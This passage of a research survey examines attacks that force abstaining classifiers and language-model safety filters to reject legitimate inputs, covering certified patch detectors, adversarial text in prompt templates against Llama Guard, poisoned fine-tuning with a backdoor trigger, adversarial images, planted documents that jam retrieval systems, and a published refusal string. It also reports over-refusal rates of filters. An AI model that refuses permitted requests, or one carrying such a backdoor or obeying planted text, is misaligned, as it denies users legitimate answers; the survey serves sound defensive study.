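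Whether this is a good trade depends on how common the two attacks are. Suppose a site receives 1,000 texts altered by RedHerring and 100 that have fooled the classifier. The check would spare its moderators about 477 needless reviews and let through about eight more wrong labels. If the site instead received 100 RedHerring texts and 1,000 that had fooled the classifier, the check would spare them about 48 reviews and let through 79 more wrong labels.

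The check has not been tested against an adaptive attack, and RedHerring would be easy to adapt. Step 4 could also require the classifier's confidence to stay below 0.9 while its label remained correct. Two of five altered film reviews that Rusert prints already meet this condition, with confidences of 0.58 and 0.83, so the check would leave their flags in place.

An attacker who wants the system to accept wrong labels could also exploit the check. A wrong label with a confidence above 0.9 would pass whatever the detector's output, so the attacker could ignore the detector and target only the classifier. PWWS is not a fair test of this attack, because it searches for changes that make the label wrong and isn't designed to continue until the classifier's confidence in that label is high.

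## Can a defence guarantee that it will not be forced to reject?

For some inputs it can, but many certificates for systems that can reject inputs prove something weaker. Suppose x is an input with the true label y, and x′ is any altered version of x within the attacker's budget. Designers usually prove one of two statements about all such versions:

- **No accepted error:** the system's output on x′ is either y or ⊥.
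- **Correct label:** the system's output on x′ is always y.

Only a correct-label certificate, which guarantees that every altered version of an input is accepted and labelled correctly, rules out forced rejection. A no-accepted-error certificate guarantees only that no altered version is accepted with a wrong label, so a system could satisfy it by rejecting every altered version. This weaker certificate is the provable counterpart of robust error with detection.

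Suppose a designer certifies 600 of 1,000 test images. If these are correct-label certificates, an attacker can force rejections on at most 400 images. If they are no-accepted-error certificates, the attacker might be able to force rejections on all 1,000.

### Classifiers with an abstain class

The certificates for RCD, the classifier that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021, are no-accepted-error certificates. Each one proves that no wrong label can get the highest score anywhere within the budget. Either the true label or the abstain class can still score highest, so an attacker may be able to force the classifier to reject a certified input. A design with several abstain classes has the same gap if its proof treats all of them as safe outcomes.

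Tramèr compared this classifier's certified results on CIFAR-10 with those of a classifier that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, which has no reject option. The table lists his figures by budget.

| Largest change to any pixel | Abstain class: no accepted error | No reject option: correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | – | 39% |
| 8/255 | 37% | 33% |
| 16/255 | 32% | – |

At a budget of 8/255, the classifier with an abstain class has certificates for 37% of the images, compared with 33% for the classifier without one. The two were trained differently, so the four-point difference does not isolate the effect of the abstain class. An attacker within that budget might still force the first classifier to reject any of its 37%, whereas the second always gives the right answer on its 33%. An owner worried mainly about denial of service would therefore get more from the second classifier.

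### Hiding an adversarial patch

Much of the work on certificates for detectors concerns a different attack, the adversarial patch. The attacker chooses where to place one small patch and may change the pixels inside it to anything, but may not touch the rest of the image. The usual example is a sticker on a road sign. The budget is the size of the patch.

Defences can use the fact that the attack is confined to one patch of the image. If a grey square covers the whole patch, the masked image is identical to the original image with the same square over it, so the attacker cannot influence how the model labels it. The defender does not know where the patch is, so must try masks in many positions.

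McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, built a detector on this idea. To protect the 28×28-pixel images of MNIST against 5×5 patches, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Cover a 7×7 square of the image and classify the result. Repeat this for all 22×22 positions of the square.
2. Examine every 3×3 block of neighbouring positions. If all nine predictions agree, the block votes for that label. Otherwise it does not vote.
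3. If all the votes are for one label, return that label. If two or more labels receive votes, raise an alarm and return no label.

The covering square is two pixels wider than the patch, so it always hides the patch completely in a 3×3 block of positions. The attacker cannot change that block's vote. If every block votes for the correct label on the clean image, at least one vote will remain correct under any patch. The system then either returns the correct label or detects a second label and raises the alarm.

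McCoyd and colleagues conclude that the defender wins either way, but this is true only if the attacker wants a wrong label. An attacker who wants an alarm only has to make one block vote for another label. On a certified image, changing that vote is sure to raise the alarm, because a correct vote remains that conflicts with it.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) object in *PatchCleanser* that an attacker can therefore force Minority Reports always to abstain, and that this could disable a fully autonomous car, which has no human driver to take over. The certificate permits this, but the evidence does not establish "always", because McCoyd and colleagues did not count how many alarms a patch could cause.

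In attacks on the underlying models without the defence, a 5×5 patch produced a wrong label of the attacker's choice on half of the 300 images tested from Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Forcing an alarm is harder in that the patch has to change nine neighbouring predictions at once, but easier in that any wrong label will do.

The full version of Minority Reports lets a block vote if the average confidence in one label, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold. With a high threshold on CIFAR-10, the system labelled 92.4% of clean images correctly without an alarm and certified 43.8%. A low threshold raised the certified share to 77.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 78.8%. More blocks vote when the threshold is low, so stray votes for a second label cause more false alarms, and an attacker can probably force an alarm more easily.

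### Returning a label without abstaining

PatchCleanser, the defence that Xiang and colleagues proposed, also starts by masking the image, but it tries to settle any disagreement between the predictions instead of raising an alarm. In its standard form it uses 36 masks, arranged so that any patch of the expected size fits completely under at least one of them. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, their formula gives masks of 64×64 pixels, spaced 33 pixels apart. The algorithm has three steps:

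1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the most common one. Keep that mask in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classify again. If all 36 of these predictions agree, return their label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

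Step 2 works because a mask that hides the patch leaves a harmless image, and a second mask should not change that image's label. If the first mask misses the patch, the label will probably change when one of the second masks covers the patch.

An image gets a certificate if the model labels the clean version correctly under every possible pair of masks, including two copies of the same mask. Together, the two masks can hide about a sixth of the picture. Under this condition, none of the three steps can return a wrong label:

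- In step 1, at least one mask hides the patch, and the model labels that masked image correctly. The predictions therefore cannot all agree on a wrong label.
- In step 2, whichever mask is already in place, at least one of the second masks hides the patch and produces a correct prediction. If all 36 predictions agree, they must be correct.
- Step 3 could return a wrong label only if the most common label in step 1 was wrong. But then the mask that hides the patch would have given a different, correct prediction, and step 2 would have tested it. All of its second-round predictions would have been correct, so the algorithm would have returned the correct label before reaching step 3.

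Since PatchCleanser never returns ⊥, its maximum rejection rate is zero on every image, certified or not. The same is true of any classifier without a reject option. PatchCleanser's certificate matters because it also guarantees that the label is right. On ImageNet, the best version labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly and had certificates for 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The other 21.8% were labelled correctly but had no certificate, so an attacker may be able to cause a wrong label on them without any warning from the defence.

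The guarantee also depends on the patch fitting under a mask. When Xiang and colleagues allowed two separate patches, each covering 1% of the image, they had to use pairs of masks. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, the certified share was 45.8% with two patches, compared with 63.2% for a single 2% patch.

Avoiding refusals takes computing time. A clean image usually needs only 36 predictions. If an attacker makes the predictions disagree, each mask whose prediction differs from the majority adds another 36, for a maximum of 1,296. An attacker who cannot force a rejection may still be able to slow the system down. Xiang and colleagues describe an alternative algorithm whose worst-case number of predictions grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but it is less accurate on clean images.

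### The 2021 comparison on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues ran both defences on ImageNet with the same masks, against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. Minority Reports reached a certified share of up to 74.3%, at a setting that reduced its clean accuracy. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, both defences had a certified share of about 60%. Xiang and colleagues warn that these figures are "not directly comparable", because Minority Reports certifies a weaker guarantee.

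The figures do permit a limited comparison. A proof that the label is always correct also proves that no wrong label gets through, so PatchCleanser's 60% meets the standard that Minority Reports uses. The reverse does not hold, so the figures do not show how many of the images certified for Minority Reports would keep their label under attack, and the number could be zero. At equal clean accuracy, PatchCleanser therefore offers the stronger guarantee on about the same share of images.

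The 74.3% is harder to compare with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. An owner with staff to handle alarms might prefer the 74.3%, but one who needs an answer every time would prefer the 62.1%. Both figures are lower bounds on the share of safe images.

A working system cannot check whether an image it receives has a certificate. The proof starts from a clean image with a known label, so researchers can only compute certificates on test sets. Xiang and colleagues therefore present the share of test images that are certified as an estimate of how robust the system will be in use, and do not claim to guarantee individual images outside the test set.

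### A guarantee that no warning will appear

PatchCleanser gives no sign when its answer might be wrong. In *CrossCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to add warnings without making every attack trigger one. They call an image "certifiably unwavering" if every patched version gets the same label as the unpatched image and triggers no warning. A mislabelled image can qualify, because the label only has to stay the same. Their published percentages count only correctly labelled images, though, so every patched version of those images is guaranteed to get the correct label with no warning.

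CrossCert runs two defences that always return a label. One is a slightly modified PatchCleanser. The other classifies many small pieces of the image separately and returns the most common label. If a patch can touch at most Δ pieces, it can switch at most Δ votes from the leading label to a rival, so it cannot change the returned label when the lead is more than 2Δ.

CrossCert returns PatchCleanser's label. It adds a warning if the voting defence gives a different label, or if PatchCleanser reaches its last step without settling the disagreement among its masked predictions. An image is certifiably unwavering if both defences have a certificate for it and agree on its label. No patch can then change either label, so the defences cannot disagree. To ensure that a certified image never reaches the last step, Zhou and colleagues modified PatchCleanser to try second masks with all the first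 masks, not only the dissenting ones.

The table shows their ImageNet results for a 2% patch, using a vision transformer, a common type of image model. The system labelled 81.79% of clean images correctly.

| What the certificate guarantees for every patched version | Share of images |
|---|---|
| If the label changes, a warning appears | 63.15% |
| The label stays correct, but a warning may appear | 57.83% |
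| The label stays correct and no warning appears | 39.52% |

A warning amounts to a rejection if the owner discards the image or hands it to a person, and Zhou and colleagues suggest such responses. On its own, the modified PatchCleanser would guarantee an answer on 57.83% of the images. Adding the voting defence raises the share of images protected against an unnoticed wrong label by about 5 percentage points, but lowers the share guaranteed a usable answer by about 18 points.

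The loss can be much larger when the voting defence is weak. One test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with a 2.4% patch and an older type of network called ResNet. The label was guaranteed to stay correct on 53.56% of the images, but only 8.65% were also guaranteed to avoid a warning. Zhou and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen training settings contributed to this.

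The certificates set an upper limit on how often an attacker could force a warning. These percentages do not show the actual rate, because Zhou and colleagues did not attack the images that lacked certificates.

### Certifying more images by warning more often

In December 2025, largely the same researchers returned to pure detection in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents HiCert, which certifies images that earlier masking detectors could not.

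The usual rule in those detectors is to warn if the label of any masked version differs from the label of the whole image. A clean image gets a certificate only if all its masked versions get the true label. If one of them gets a wrong label, an attacker could put a patch under that mask and try to give the whole image and all the other masked versions the same wrong label. If this succeeded, the detector would not warn.

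HiCert adds a confidence threshold, τ. It also warns if any masked version gets the same label as the whole image but with confidence below τ. It can then certify an image even if some masked versions get wrong labels, as long as the model's confidence in each of those labels is below τ.

The proof uses the mask that hides the patch. Whatever the attacker does, the prediction under that mask is the same as for the clean image under the same mask. If this prediction is correct, it differs from the wrong label that the attacker has produced for the whole image, so HiCert warns. If it is wrong, its confidence is below τ, and HiCert warns either because the label differs from that of the whole image or because the confidence is too low.

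Zhou and colleagues measured two kinds of mistake on clean images. The false alert ratio is the share of correctly labelled images that trigger a warning, and the false silent ratio is the share of wrongly labelled images that trigger no warning. The table shows the results for ImageNet with a 2% patch and a model that labels 82.5% of clean images correctly.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | False alert ratio | False silent ratio |
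|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rule | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 1.3% |

With τ at 0.9, HiCert certifies nearly every image that the model labels correctly, but it also warns about more than four fifths of those images even without an attack. With τ at 1, it warns about every image and so never misses an attack. Zhou and colleagues call this a trivial detector.

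The certified accuracy stays high because it includes images that trigger a warning when clean. McCoyd and colleagues counted an image only if its clean version got the right label without a warning. By that stricter count, HiCert's certified share at τ = 0.8 is 42.4%, well below the 69.3% of the earlier rule.

Zhou and colleagues defend the extra warnings by arguing that safety comes before usefulness in critical systems, and compare them to false alarms from earthquake detectors. Their test with real patches supports the claim about safety. For 94% of the images in one ImageNet comparison, HiCert caught every harmful version that the attack produced, while the earlier rule did so for 67.2%.

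But that test did not count warnings forced on images that kept their correct label. If both use the same model and masks, HiCert must be at least as exposed to these as the earlier rule, because it warns whenever the earlier rule does and in some other cases. The false alert ratio gives only a minimum for this exposure. At τ = 0.8, HiCert withholds 48.6% of the model's correct answers without any attack.

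### Undoing a rejection by searching nearby

For ordinary changes to pixels, a proof by Tramèr connects the two kinds of certificate. If a detector is robust at a distance of ε, meaning that it labels the clean input correctly and accepts no wrong label within ε, it contains enough information to recover the correct label from any change of up to ε/2. He constructs a classifier that does this as follows:

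1. Run the detector on the input it receives, x′. If the detector accepts x′, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search for any input z within ε/2 of x′ that the detector accepts. Return the label of z.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on a clean input x, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to get x′. If the detector accepts x′, the label is correct, because x′ is within ε of x. If it rejects x′, there is an accepted input for the search to find, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x′.

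The search may find some other input, z. The distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to x′ plus the distance from x′ to z, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted z, so the label of z must be correct.

Suppose the system accepts a clean input and labels it correctly, and the input has a no-accepted-error certificate at 8/255. An attacker who changes each pixel by at most 4/255 can therefore still make the detector return ⊥, but an ideal search would recover the correct label. This guarantee does not extend to changes between 4/255 and 8/255, because the search might not reach an accepted input or might find one more than 8/255 from the original.

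The search is hard to carry out. The sign reader that checks a digital signature, described earlier, is an extreme case. Suppose an attacker changes some pixels of a 100×100 greyscale photograph by one brightness step each. The reader would accept the original, which is nearby. But each pixel has three possible original values, so there are 3 to the power of 10,000 candidates, and nothing about a rejected candidate shows whether it is close to the right one.

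A neural network's rejection score gives more guidance because the search can follow its gradient. But like PGD, the search can get stuck at a point where the detector still rejects the input. Tramèr calls the exact problem intractable and does not offer his construction as a practical defence.

An imperfect search could still help. If it finds an accepted input within ε/2, the proof applies, and if it fails, the system can return ⊥ as before. However, the proof assumes that the attacker has used at most half of the detector's budget. If the attacker has used all of it, the search can reach inputs up to 1.5ε from the original, where the detector may accept wrong labels. The system would then output a wrong label instead of harmlessly rejecting the input.

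The detector must also be as robust as its designers believe. Tramèr used his proof to check 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% robust accuracy with detection against perturbations of up to 2.9 in Euclidean distance. That implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the evaluators used weak attacks. If so, a search for nearby accepted inputs would often return wrong labels.

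Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. This is the same rule as Laidlaw and Feizi's simple defence, with γ\* set to ε/2. The conversion doubles the distance at which the system avoids accepted errors, but it can lose correct answers. If the classifier makes mistakes just beyond ε/2 from x, a tiny change to x is now enough to force a rejection, whereas the original classifier would still give the right label after any change of up to ε/2.

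Tramèr points out that the proof does not extend to patches, because patch size does not behave like a distance. An image with a sticker on the left and the same image with a sticker on the right each differ from the original by one small patch. They differ from each other in two places, which no single small patch can cover, so the step that adds the two distances fails. But a defender can cover every possible patch position with a modest number of masks. PatchCleanser can therefore try every mask, whereas searching through all small changes to all the pixels is infeasible.

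## Can language-model safety filters be made to block legitimate requests?

A language model generates text in reply to a request, or prompt. Companies that offer one usually add a safety filter, a model or rule that blocks requests or replies it classifies as unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a separate language model that labels a conversation "safe" or "unsafe" and gives the type of violation. Such a filter is a detector, and blocking a request is a form of rejection. Developers also train the main model to decline harmful requests itself, which makes it resemble an abstaining classifier.

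Safety filters reject some legitimate requests even when nobody attacks them. Researchers call this over-refusal and measure it with harmless prompts that contain alarming words. One collection, XSTest, includes a student's question about how not to "bomb" a test. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4% on XSTest for a new filter. This is the rejection rate for unusually difficult prompts without an attack, and it does not measure how often an attacker can force the filter to reject legitimate requests.

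### Adding text to a prompt template

Many programs put the user's words into a template, a fixed text that might include instructions for formatting the answer, before sending them to the language model. Any text that an attacker adds to the template goes out with every request. The added text works like a universal perturbation, because the attacker chooses it once, without knowing what the user will ask. The attacker's budget limits the number of characters added instead of the distance from the original input. The filter receives the template and the user's words as one message, so it cannot distinguish between them.

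Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, considered four kinds of attacker:

- A white-box attacker can add text to the template and knows the filter's parameters.
- A black-box attacker can add text to the template but can only send requests to the system and read its replies.
- A poisoning attacker can add examples to the data used to fine-tune the model, but cannot change the user's template.
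- A backdoor attacker can do both, and trains the model to refuse whenever a chosen sentence appears in the request.

The white-box attack starts with an openly harmful request that the filter reliably blocks, then shortens and disguises it. Each round works as follows:

1. Use the filter's gradients to find 24 replacements for single tokens (words or parts of words) that should make the output "unsafe" more likely.
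2. Create 8 more candidates by deleting tokens that seem to have little influence on the output.
3. Add each candidate to 12 harmless prompts, and discard it if the filter blocks too few of them. The cut-off is 60%.
4. Give the remaining candidates a score, and start the next round from the one with the lowest.

The score is L + 0.0001n² + 0.1s. L is the filter's average loss for the output "unsafe", so it falls as a block becomes more likely. The text has n characters, and s measures how close its meaning is to that of the original harmful request. A 180-character text has a length penalty of 3.24, while a 30-character text has a penalty of 0.09. The similarity term adds at most about 0.1, so the search mainly favors shorter text until the text is very short.

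A text can have low similarity to one harmful request and still not look innocent. For example, one of Zhang and colleagues' published results is a short jumble that still names a violent crime. Someone skimming a long template might miss it, but anyone who read it would probably be suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues tested Vicuna, an open chat model that declines harmful requests itself, and three versions of Llama Guard. The harmless prompts were general questions, programming tasks, and problems in maths, logic and reading comprehension. The researchers used separate prompts for the search and the test, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The table gives the average percentage of harmless test prompts that each model rejected.

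| Model | Any text, at the end | English words only, at the end | Listed toxic words also banned, at the end | Any text, random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3 | 93.1 | 81.3 | 53.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 79.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna | 99.9 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 94.3 |

The English-only texts used against Llama Guard 3 averaged 30 characters. Banning a list of toxic words from these texts raised the average to 49 characters without reducing the success rate. The result with the ban is the best evidence that an attacker can force a real mistake, because blocking a message that contains an obviously harmful phrase is somewhat defensible.

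Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to attack. The average success rate across the study's seven settings rose from about 76% on the first version to 93% on the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the developers paid too little attention to false positives. Another possible reason is that the later versions react more strongly to fragments of harmful text, which would also help them catch real violations.

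The attack worked better on short requests than on long ones. General questions usually had fewer than 300 characters, while logic and programming problems often had more than 1,000, so the added text made up a smaller part of the longer messages.

Without access to the filter's parameters, the attacker has to replace, delete and rearrange words at random and see which versions get blocked. This still blocked 85.1% of requests on Llama Guard 3, with texts averaging 12 characters, but 52.7% on GPT-3.5 and 15.5% on GPT-4o. Text optimised for Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2 but only 0.7% on GPT-4o.

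Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons step by step. This is doubtful, since OpenAI did not train GPT-4o to reason at length before answering. Both OpenAI models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to current commercial systems.

### What the tested mitigations cost

Zhang and colleagues tested the white-box attack against two defences developed for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful requests past a filter. One defence randomly alters the request before the filter processes it, to break up the attacker's text. The other adds a second optimised text that is supposed to counteract the attacker's.

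Neither defence brought the denial-of-service attack's success rate below about 40%, and both made the filter much less accurate. With the second defence, or with one form of the random alteration, the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones when nobody was attacking.

Reading the template takes much less effort. The attacker's text sits in a settings page or a file on the user's computer, and deleting it ends the attack. Zhang and colleagues advise users to check the whole process by hand if many requests start to fail.

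### Poisoned fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. In the simpler of the two poisoning attacks, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models on 10 examples, each pairing a harmless question with a refusal. GPT-3.5 then refused 57.4% of harmless requests, and GPT-4o refused 2.3%.

The backdoor attack used 20 examples to teach the model to refuse only when a certain sentence appeared. The sentence was about following instructions and would look normal in a template. When the sentence was present, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

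The paper's introduction describes this result as 20 examples making ChatGPT "universally deny" 78% of requests. That figure applies only to GPT-3.5, and only if the attacker also gets the trigger sentence into each request.

### How realistic is the access?

Zhang and colleagues list several ways an attacker could get text into a user's prompt template. The attacker could exploit a flaw in the user's software, publish a template online for people to copy, or control a file that an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) adds to its prompts. For poisoning, the attacker could be an employee or could compromise a company that fine-tunes models for others.

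Zhang and colleagues used AnythingLLM, a program for building language-model applications, as a case study. A public database listed 46 vulnerabilities in the program, most of them involving illegal access to files. Once the adversarial text was in the template of a maths tool built with AnythingLLM, Llama Guard 3 blocked almost every request. The case study demonstrates the effect of the text, but its evidence that an attacker could insert the text is the list of vulnerabilities.

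Someone with this much access can usually do worse than cause refusals. They could rewrite the template so that the model gives wrong answers or reveals the user's data. One flaw that Zhang and colleagues cite, in a database tool called Vanna, could give an attacker control of the entire system. Likewise, anyone who can add 20 examples to the fine-tuning data could try to teach the model something more harmful than refusing.

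Such an attacker may draw less suspicion by causing refusals than by making a program stop working, because users are used to refusals and may blame a run of them on an overcautious filter. Even so, the template attack seems to add little to what these attackers can already do. Forced refusals matter more when the attacker can only supply content, such as an image or a document, that the victim then chooses to use.

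### Images that users pass on

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, attacked filters that check images together with text. In their attack, the attacker slightly alters ordinary photographs and posts them online. When someone downloads one and uploads it to an image editor or a question-answering service, the filter blocks the request. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the victim's software, but the altered image must trigger the filter whatever the user requests.

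The attack uses projected gradient descent to make the filter more likely to output "unsafe" for a sample of prompts, and to move the image's internal features towards those of a collection of violent, sexual or otherwise forbidden images. Moving the features helps because filters tend to flag such images whatever the accompanying text.

Shi and colleagues tested four filters on photographs from two datasets, after removing any that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged before they were altered. The prompts were realistic requests that the attack had not used in its search. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255, it succeeded 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the filter and the dataset. Halving that limit lowered the success rate only to 70% to 81%.

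The attacker could also choose which violation the filter reported. In one test, Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled 80.6% of the altered images as violent crime. Such a label could do more harm than a simple refusal if the service suspends users for repeated violations.

The attacker needs the filter's parameters, which are public for all four filters. Images made for one filter fooled another at most 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues see this as an advantage for a company that wants to disrupt a competitor without affecting its own service. But it also means the attacker has to know which filter the target uses, and commercial services often keep that private.

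Ordinary image processing gave little protection. At the smaller budget, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing the images reduced it to 61.4%. Shi and colleagues describe the attack's changes as imperceptible, based on example images and an automatic distortion score. That score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 when they doubled the budget, so the larger changes may be visible in some photographs.

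Attackers can hide harmful requests in images, so leaving images unchecked would be risky. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) recommends filters that also read images, but warns that these filters refuse more harmless requests, which attackers could exploit to cause denial of service.

### Documents that stop a system from answering

A retrieval system answers questions from a store of documents. It finds the few documents most similar to the question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Outsiders can often add to the store, for example if it contains web pages, reviews or customer complaints.

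Some language-model systems answer questions using documents they retrieve. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single planted document can stop such a system from answering a particular question, an attack called "jamming". A business might use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, or a person might use it to hide news reports about a criminal record.

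The planted document begins with the question itself, which got it retrieved more than 97% of the time. The rest is a string of 50 tokens that the attacker refines in rounds. In each round, the attacker tries 32 replacements for one token and keeps the version that brings the system's reply closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries. A service could make this difficult by limiting or monitoring queries, but Shafran and colleagues leave such measures to later research.

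The tests covered six open models and questions from two datasets, counting only questions that the system had answered before the attack. Once the planted document was in place, between 28% and 73% of these questions went unanswered, depending on the model, the dataset and other settings. The planted documents never turned up in searches for other questions.

Some of these failures were not safety refusals. Shafran and colleagues counted any reply that failed to answer the question, and the system's instructions told the model to reply "I don't know" if it could not answer. Jamming therefore exploits a system's general willingness to abstain, which comes only partly from its safety training.

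Documents made for one model rarely worked on another. On eight larger or commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they jammed at most 13% of questions. Shafran and colleagues also ran the search directly against three commercial models, with ten questions each. The resulting documents jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. This test is too small to establish how vulnerable large models are.

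Shafran and colleagues compared three small models and found Llama-2-7B the easiest to jam, although a well-known benchmark ranked it the most trustworthy of the three. Three models are weak evidence of a general pattern, but a model that declines whenever an answer might be harmful could plausibly give attackers more ways to cause a refusal.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that directly targets the model's safety training. The attacker plants a text containing an openly harmful request and an instruction to respond to that request instead of the user's question. The model refuses, so the user gets no answer. With one planted text per question, the attack stopped GPT-4 from answering 79% of the questions in one dataset and about 25% in each of two others. An attacker who knows the retrieval software can write one text that covers several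 similar questions.

Before the attack, the system failed to answer 43% of the questions in the first dataset and 13% in the other two. Suo and colleagues removed these questions, so the attack's success rates exclude them.

Shafran and colleagues argue that a refusal is harder to notice than a false answer, because it contains no claim that anyone can check and because models often refuse for no good reason. Without any attack, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place. An attacker who can plant a document could instead try to plant a false answer, which may do more harm, but a refusal is enough for someone who only wants to hide a bad review.

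Shafran and colleagues had more success with defences than Zhang and colleagues did. Their optimised documents look like gibberish, so they had a high perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The average was 291, compared with 16 for normal documents. Rewording each question before the search reduced the share of jammed questions to between 2% and 16%. However, when there was no attack, rewording also made the system lose its answer on 5% to 14% of questions, while it gained answers on others.

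SecAlign and StruQ are defences that train models to ignore instructions in documents. In a test with 20 questions, SecAlign limited jamming to between 5% and 20%, but StruQ made the optimised documents more effective in most cases. An attacker could also weaken the perplexity check by searching for text that reads naturally.

### Refusal triggers in real products

Until 2026, anyone could make Anthropic's Claude models refuse by getting them to read a particular string. Anthropic had published the string so that developers could test how their applications handled refusals. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* how an attacker could put it in a web page, a support ticket or a log file that a Claude-based application would later read. The attacker didn't have to search for an input that the filter would wrongly block, because the models were meant to refuse when they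 read the string.

Many applications save the conversation and send it to the model again with each new message, so one copy of the string could make every later request fail until someone removed it. Frichette recommends deleting the string from incoming text, resetting the conversation after a refusal and watching for sudden increases in refusals. According to Frichette, Anthropic had disabled the trigger by May 2026.

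*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, reports that someone left the refusal string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page and that the agent's session ended every time it loaded the page. This is a single first-person account, but the method would have been easy because anyone with a Wikipedia account can edit a talk page.

Malware makers have tried something similar. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* describes a program that begins with forbidden text in a comment, which is ignored when the code runs. An AI scanner reading from the top might refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious part, though conventional scanning methods still work. The analyst's request is legitimate, but the file comes from the attacker, who benefits if the refusal leaves it unexamined. If the system lets unexamined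 files through, the denial of service also leads to a missed attack.

The harm from a refusal also depends on what the product does next. Fortune (2026) reported in June that requests flagged by one of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would visibly fall back to an older model, and that developers using the model through their own software would receive a reason for the refusal. If an attacker forced a flag in such a system, the user would get a weaker answer instead of none, and would know that the request had been flagged.

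### Prompt-injection detectors

Applications that read outside text often have a filter for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the text to divert the model from its task. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, June 2026) tested three such filters: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset and kept it there for all other tests.

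The study mainly measures how many injections the detectors miss, and how confident they are when they do. It also includes 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of these, and the two versions of Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 19% and 13%. ProtectAI-v2 also flagged 40% of a set of harmless documents. As with the web-agent defences described earlier, the false alarm rate depended heavily on the test data.

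The attacker in Biswas's study only rewrites real injections to look harmless. No one in the study tried to get harmless text flagged, so its false alarm rates measure only over-refusal.

One experiment gives weak evidence that forcing false alarms might be easy. Biswas tested whether a short note stating that the content was safe, added to malicious inputs, would fool a language model acting as the detector. On the larger Prompt-Guard-2, the note instead raised the average score from 0.029 to 0.353, far above the threshold of 0.004. An attacker might be able to get a harmless document blocked by adding the same note, but the experiment cannot confirm this because all of its inputs were already malicious.

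Attackers can also delay a filter's decision without changing it. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes text planted in web pages that makes the filter protecting an AI agent reason for much longer before giving a verdict. This resource-exhaustion attack can delay the agent even if the verdict is "safe".

An attacker may be able to get a document blocked without fooling the detector. They could add an obvious injection to a shared document or an email thread, and the detector would be right to flag it. Whether this counts as a false alarm is debatable, as it is for the flags in Rusert's RedHerring attack. But if the application responds by discarding the whole document, the user loses the legitimate content along with the injection.

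## What makes forced rejection harder, and what does it cost?

A designer can make forced rejection harder by shrinking the region where the system abstains, but that region also protects users from wrong labels. Chen and colleagues proved how these two effects are linked for one simple design.

Laidlaw and Feizi's simple defence rejects every input within a fixed distance of a base classifier's decision boundary. Chen and colleagues write that distance as δε, where ε is the attacker's full budget and δ is between 0 and 1.

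Their Theorem 1 limits s(α), the share of inputs for which the attacker can force a rejection with a change of up to αε or cause an accepted error with a change of up to ε:

s(α) ≤ R(ε′), where ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

R(ε′) is the base classifier's standard robust error at ε′.

Suppose the attacker gets an input rejected by changing it by at most αε. The base classifier must then give different labels to the rejected version and some other point within δε of it. At least one of those labels is wrong, and both points are within (α + δ)ε of the original input, so the base classifier makes an error within that distance.

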